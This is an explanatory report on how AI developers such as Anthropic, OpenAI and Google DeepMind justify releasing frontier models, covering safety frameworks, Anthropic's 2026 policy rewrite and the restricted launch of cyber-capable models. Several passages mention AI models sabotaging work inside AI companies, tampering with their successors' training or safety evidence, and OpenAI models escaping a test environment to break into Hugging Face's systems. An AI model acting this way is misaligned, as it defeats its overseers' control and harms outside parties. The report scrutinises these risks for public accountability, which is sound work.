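# How AI developers justify releasing frontier models under competition, and what outsiders can check

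## What developers publish at a launch and who decides on release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). When one of them launches a new model, it also publishes documents describing the dangers it looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. The company's own executives decide whether to release the model, and the company itself writes the documents in which it defends that decision.

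### From training to general release

A model goes through several stages before the public can use it. During training, researchers build and adjust the model and run it in closed test environments. Internal deployment comes next, when the company's own staff and systems start using the model, often before any public release. Some models then go to a limited group of outside users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Under a related arrangement called trusted access, vetted users get a less restricted version of a model than everyone else. At general release, anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use the model.

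The risks of a model change as it moves from research to internal and then external deployment. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists containment for research, close monitoring of the model's behavior for internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse for external deployment. Internal deployment is the stage outsiders can observe least, and it can be dangerous even though no one outside the company can use the model yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies AI systems used heavily inside AI companies as a near-term concern, because such a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge its safety.

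### The documents

The most general document is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks describe capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company owes the public stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

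METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The company committed in it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later.

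METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025. The list does not include the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Publishing these policies began as a voluntary practice, but California's SB 53 and a European code of practice have since added legal duties.

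Frameworks also change, sometimes quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and the first was a complete rewrite. Comparing a launch with what the developer promised therefore requires the version in force on the launch date. Outsiders can find it, since Anthropic keeps earlier versions online with their dates, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions from May 2024 to April 2026.

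A system card, which some developers call a model card, covers a particular model and comes out at its launch. In it, the developer reports the model's scores on tests of ability, its known limitations, and the results of safety tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It is the first place to look for how a new model performed on a biology test or how often it deceived its testers.

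Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all of its publicly available models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed. In each report, Anthropic describes the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and the protections against each, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk given rival models.

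Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has already analyzed in public. For a smaller improvement, readers may get a new system card while the company's overall argument about risk is months old.

The last type of document, the safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries used safety cases first, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, takes aviation and nuclear power as its models. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that equal rigor will be hard to reach with AI. A system card can list test results without explaining how they support a decision, whereas a safety case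 has to connect each result to the conclusion, so critics can point to the step that fails. Google DeepMind already uses the term for its own reviews. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it has required them since September 2025 for large internal rollouts as well as external launches, once a model reaches certain thresholds.

### One model through the chain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out each step from testing a model to deciding whether to release it. Suppose a developer following these steps has trained Heron, an invented model with invented scores.

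To find out what a determined attacker could get out of Heron, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. One set of automated tests covers the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. The company decided in advance that a score of, say, 70 percent on the tests would be a sign that a model may have reached High, and Heron scores 74 percent.

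Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or expert red-teaming. OpenAI tells its evaluators to treat any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users tend to find better ways to draw them out after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document the company wrote to meet its legal duties, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. The group rates Heron High.

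The company must then choose safeguards. Staff list the plausible routes from the model to the harm, and for each route they name a safeguard, a way to measure it and the level it must reach. One route is a jailbreak, in which an amateur gets Heron to answer requests it would normally refuse. To prevent this, the company adds a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company requires the classifier to stop at least 98 of every 100 attack attempts in testing, and it stops 99.

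The residual risk, which remains after the safeguards are applied, here includes the one attempt in a hundred that gets through. Staff describe it in a Safeguards Report, along with the routes to harm, the measured strength of each safeguard and any notable gaps in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted launch. Its standard is that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but leaves the group to decide what counts as sufficient. Two careful people could therefore read the same reports on Heron and disagree about whether one in a hundred is small enough, without either misreading the framework.

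When the group judges the remaining risk, it also considers which models from other companies have crossed the threshold and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This lets a developer make a marginal risk argument, which is the claim that a release is acceptable because it adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. An outsider could easily confirm the public acknowledgment, but would find it much harder to check the judgment about overall risk.

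The group's recommendation on Heron goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it. If leadership approves, the company records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. At a major launch, it publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each category of danger, its reasons for release and, for a model above High, information about the safeguards. It reserves the right to summarize or redact this material. The public therefore sees an edited account of the two internal reports, and an outsider who doubts the figure of 99 in 100 has to attack the classifier and count the results.

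The level above High, called Critical, covers abilities that open up a new kind of threat. Safeguards for a Critical model must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had no such model when it wrote the framework in April 2025. It first assigned the rating in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, to a model with Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

### Who signs

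At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, give final approval to each risk report and to the development and release plans that follow from it. In its October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer.

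Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of the board's directors and, over time, a majority of them. If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the two executives need both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a report and must approve the choice of reviewers, though the review may stay private. These approval and review powers apply to the periodic report, and Anthropic's approval procedure gives neither body a vote on an ordinary launch. The Trust's strongest influence over release decisions is therefore indirect, through its power to choose directors.

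Anthropic promises to show the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both. The advisory group studies the evidence most closely but cannot overrule the executives. In 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee had the formal power to delay a launch over safety concerns. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit board and this committee in September 2026. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. In *Personal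 statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked the rest of the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's deliberations do not meet that standard because they are private.

It is harder to tell who approves a release at Google DeepMind. The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical threshold. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, describes the approver as an "appropriate corporate governance body", which doesn't identify a specific office or committee. The April 2026 version added a section on governance, but the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that section thin and criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited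 accountability to outsiders.

### Why the date matters

All of these people work under commercial pressure, because the timing of a launch affects how much money a model earns. A developer spends heavily on computing power and staff before a model earns anything, and many customers can easily switch to a competitor's model. If a rival will release something better in six months, a one-month delay removes a sixth of the time the company can sell the best product on the market. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company's leaders credited commercial competition with driving progress. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post also said that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and it described OpenAI's own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic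 likewise concedes that safety work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

The company that a delay would hurt also writes the documents on whether a delay is necessary. Anthropic requires that any outside organization reviewing its risk reports have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the same rule applies to the individual reviewers and their superiors. The employees who draft the reports and the chief executive who approves them could not meet that standard. They do know the model far better than any outsider, and publishing a false test score is risky because independent evaluators may repeat the test. The pressure to avoid a delay is more likely to affect judgments that no one can check by repeating a test, such as whether a result means the model has crossed a threshold, or whether one successful attack in a hundred is few enough.

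## Anthropic's 2026 policy change: promises that depend on what competitors do

Under Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop on its own, at great cost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities in question. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

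### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until then, Anthropic had promised, in wording quoted by GovAI, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, which Anthropic has applied since May 2025, mainly protects against people with limited resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic never fully defined the higher levels, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to include protecting a model's weights from state-backed thieves. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

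The commitment had an exception that many readers seem to have overlooked. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore overstates the old commitment when its introduction describes it as made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

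The 2026 policy therefore changed the default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it only if a rival behaved badly. It now starts from a lower level and must do more only if it has evidence that rivals are doing more, or that it is well ahead of them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack good information about its rivals, and the new policy lets it go ahead in that situation, whereas the old one favored caution.

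### What took its place

Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to have in place regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It believes the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarizes both sets from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

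| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers and trusted access | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
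| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers with skilled staff |
| Carry out sabotage where people rely on it heavily, above all inside AI companies | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in risk reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
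| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage on its own, but does not guarantee this. It states no such expectation for new weapons, where the recommendation would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND for protecting model weights from states. Under its old policy, Anthropic included meeting that standard among its own future obligations. GovAI found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The change weakens its commitments to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous.

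The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers, along with a reference to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. The company gave no reason. Two months later it withheld a model from the public because the model was good at finding software flaws, a danger for which the company's main safety policy had no threshold.

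To keep up the pressure on its own staff, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy work and model behavior. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Another is to keep a central record of all critical development work and use AI to search it for suspicious behavior by employees or models. Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding, and missing one does not delay any model. The company grades its own progress and says it will try to avoid making a goal easier merely because it failed to reach it. It keeps old roadmaps online, so outsiders can compare them with later versions.

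The new policy also requires Anthropic to state in its risk reports whether its models have crossed the thresholds in the table and whether it meets the corresponding industry recommendations. Readers could therefore learn from Anthropic itself that its safeguards fall short of what it considers adequate. Under the old policy, such an admission would have implied a pause, but now Anthropic only has to publish it.

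Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July. In April, it dropped the requirement that separate internal reviewers comment on each risk report and promised to seek comprehensive internal feedback instead. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February text covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May text also covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but it requires a more capable model, which must be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In July, Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who hold regular clearance and began requiring the public version to disclose each redaction.

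### The arithmetic of a shared risk

Anthropic justifies the rewrite mainly by pointing to a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off. The total danger from AI depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. The company wrote in February and again in July that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

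Invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one catastrophe happens is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent.

If one developer stops and no rival fills the gap, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 percent.

A developer that stops gives up all its revenue from new models, but four-fifths of the danger remains. This is true of each of the five. If all five keep going for this reason, the risk stays at 4.9 percent, although they could bring it to zero by stopping together. With twenty such developers, the total risk would be 18.2 percent, and one developer leaving would reduce it by only 0.8 percentage points. Each company's share of the danger therefore looks smaller as new entrants increase the total.

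The example so far assumes that rivals don't react to the pause. Suppose instead that the remaining four take over the customers of the developer that stopped, hurry their next models and cut back on testing, so that each now poses a 1.5 percent risk. The total rises to 5.9 percent, and the pause has made the world less safe. Stopping reduces the total only if each rival's risk stays below about 1.25 percent, a quarter higher than before. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of how much rivals would speed up.

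Rivals might even slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, in part because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work with. If rivals depend on the leader in this way, and the leader's pause cuts each rival's risk to 0.8 percent, the total risk drops to 3.2 percent. But the paper is about a slowdown by all American developers, and a single company's pause would leave the other companies' models available to learn from.

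A marginal risk argument also depends on whether the risks from different models are independent. The argument is strongest when a would-be attacker can get the same help from any of five models, because withdrawing one of them changes almost nothing. It is much weaker for sabotage by a company's own models, because a rival's equally dangerous model adds a second source of danger without reducing the first.

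### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic defines a marginal risk argument as one that weighs its own models against "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is a large assumption. In the example above, each of the five developers would treat the risks from the other four as unavoidable, while its own models added to the risks the others treated that way.

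The policy adds requirements when Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole poses a high absolute risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. The risk report must then set out what Anthropic knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its conclusion, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

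This gives the Trust a veto in the cases where Anthropic would be most tempted to blame rivals. But Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a major role, and it assigns questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who approve reports when no vote is required. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could present the comparison with competitors as a supporting point. Outsiders can check whether a report contains that comparison, but they can't easily tell how much it counted in the decision, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the votes.

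### When rivals' conduct requires a delay

Appendix A of the policy contains the promises that depend directly on competitors. Two of its three scenarios can require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has such a model or is about to have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a rival catches up, Anthropic may therefore proceed even if it still lacks that argument.

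The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when the race is closer and Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can. If it had four such competitors and only three could make that argument, this scenario would not require it to delay.

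The remaining scenario, "General upleveling", applies to models of any ability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

No scenario in the appendix requires a delay when Anthropic has close rivals and at least one of them is careless, even though Anthropic describes this situation as likely in its argument for the rewrite. The company addressed the gap in April 2026 by adding a sentence, absent from version 3.0, that says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. The addition allows a pause but does not require one.

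An outsider would struggle to establish that any of the scenarios applies, because that requires knowing about unreleased models at several companies and how well their safeguards work. Anthropic concedes that it will often have to rely on its own judgment.

### The company's case and its critics

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also carried the remark. The company also gives other reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests proved too ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company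 supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models arrived before such studies could finish.

Anthropic also found the political climate hostile to regulation and the higher security levels unattainable. RAND describes its top level, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and says reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to secure the weights against states in the time available were a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions on use that would amount to one. He argued that without a clear demonstration of danger, the rest of the world would see such a pause as crying wolf.

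Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem and rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would prefer a joint stop to a joint race, yet each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity, but this is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, where a player also gains when someone else holds back. The comparison would fail if some of these companies preferred the race even to a stop that everyone kept. Promises to match careful rivals would then achieve little, and only a government could make those companies stop.

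Critics objected most strongly to the way Anthropic had described the old promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long-standing critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. He argued that a commitment the company can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment. Another participant said that people had relied on the promise to pause in choosing their careers.

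Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally and has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also rejects the alternative of keeping the old text until the company needed the exception. He argues that this would have taught rivals that a safety promise lasts until it becomes inconvenient, and he doubts that using the exception would have alarmed anyone.

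GovAI's analysts at first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to view it more favorably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise the company would break. But they thought something was lost, because releasing a model in breach of the old commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They expect no such reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and proceeds anyway. They also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

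Anthropic's strongest argument is that the old promise would not have held. Karnofsky, who has inside knowledge of the company, doesn't believe that such a policy will make any frontier developer pause for long on its own. But the same reasoning gives reason to doubt the new promises. The board can amend Appendix A after consulting the Trust, just as it replaced the commitment to pause, and a duty to delay would be as much of a competitive disadvantage then as it is now. The collective action problem also doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little else. GovAI suggested minimum spending or staffing for the roadmap's safety goals, and board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could adopt both with little disadvantage, whatever its rivals did.

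### What Anthropic offers to do alone

In June 2026, Anthropic discussed the conditions for a joint pause in more detail in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper considers the prospect of AI systems that design and train their own successors. Claude already wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May. The paper argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that institutions and safety research can catch up.

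Anthropic offers to do research and diplomacy without waiting for rivals. Its in-house institute will study, with others, how developers could verify that a competitor has stopped, and will bring together officials, researchers and other companies and publish the results. If such verification existed, Anthropic writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of the company's own behavior, which is weaker than the promise it had withdrawn in February.

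A coordinated pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheated could take the lead. Anthropic concedes that it could pause alone immediately, but argues that this would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation it wants.

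The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a pledge to slow down only if every rival does so "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will refuse. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, for example, would never slow down. The magazine also noted that the paper came out days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The timing can't establish a motive, and the objection to the pledge holds whatever the motive was.

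Felstead (2026) points out that antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors, might also prevent developers from coordinating a pause. If so, even companies that wanted to pause together would need the government's help.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026), proposed something Anthropic could do alone. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else kept access to it. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he argued that a company that calls for one while holding the best model should begin with its own research. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but rivals could use the model to build a better one. The proposal would still slow the leader, which would give up less than it would in a full pause.

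Employees of several competing companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, though it is sometimes taken for an Anthropic proposal. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. In a passage Reece (2026) reproduces, the signatories argue that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks.

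The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They also did not commit their employers to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to slow down later, with support from a third party.

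The statement followed a breach in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI did so without a treaty, a verification system or a matching promise from Anthropic. However, it paused after an accident, whereas Anthropic's old policy had promised to pause before one could happen.

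## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: withheld in April, released with filters in June

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to organizations that would use it to defend software. Its new policy did not require it to withhold the model. On June 9, it put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with filters that send certain requests to a weaker model.

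### What the April tests found

Anthropic began wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, the day its rewritten safety policy took effect. It first reviewed the model's behavior for 24 hours, a step it had never taken before, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. Staff then found that the model could discover previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write code to exploit them.

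*Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic announced the defensive program, gives three examples of flaws the model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement, so outside experts could examine them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets readers check later that the company had the details in April. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was much harder to check at the time.

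Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking puzzles Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw in real software from a general description. Mythos Preview did this on the first try in 83 percent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

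The gap was far larger in a test that required working exploits. Researchers gave the models 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser and asked for code that could read and copy a secret. Opus 4.6 had earlier managed such exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8 percent of 250 attempts, according to figures Anthropic published in June. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier a real attacker would also have to get past.

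An outside tester, which Anthropic did not name, tried Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. The model completed an attack that no other frontier model had completed and that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model could attack small, poorly protected networks by itself, but they don't show how it would do against a well-defended one, because none of the test networks had active defenders.

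### A restriction the policy did not require

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. For the dangers it does cover, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and it expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it sold the model to everyone. The company therefore gave up sales that its own rules allowed. But because the restriction was not required by any rule, there were no set conditions for lifting it.

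Anthropic chose who got access. Its eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. These partners and the more than 40 other organizations in the program shared up to $100 million in usage credits, and open-source security groups received $4 million in donations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and $125 per million output tokens.

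Anthropic monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their cybersecurity requests, because defensive work often looks like an attack. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell which organizations had a chance to look for flaws in their own services.

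The restriction also drew attention to the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a draft post about the model's dangers had already leaked through a misconfigured website system. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were real, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of stressing the danger to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology.

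Anthropic said in April that it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to all its users. To do that, it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. It did not say how often attacks could succeed before it would consider the safeguards too weak.

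### One model in two versions

By June, Anthropic's best model had become better at hacking. Anthropic launched it in two versions with the same weights: Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, for the Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, with the filters, for everyone else. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions gives the scores of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. It produced a working Firefox exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's strongest model on general sale. ExploitBench divides an attack on the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into 16 measurable achievements. Mythos 5 reached 78 percent of them, Mythos Preview 69 percent, Opus 4.8 40 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 34 percent. On this evidence, Anthropic could not argue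 that the public could already buy the same hacking ability from a rival, so the case for the launch depended on the filters.

The cybersecurity filters work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If it detects something suspicious, the conversation goes to a classifier, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the request. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model takes many steps by itself, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

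When the filters block a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. Programmers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason unless they have turned on automatic rerouting. Nearly all hacking tasks trigger the filters, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does, but this holds only for attackers who can't get around the filters.

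The filters for biology and chemistry are cruder. Anthropic decided to send most requests in these fields to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert outperformed all three teams that had one. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools.

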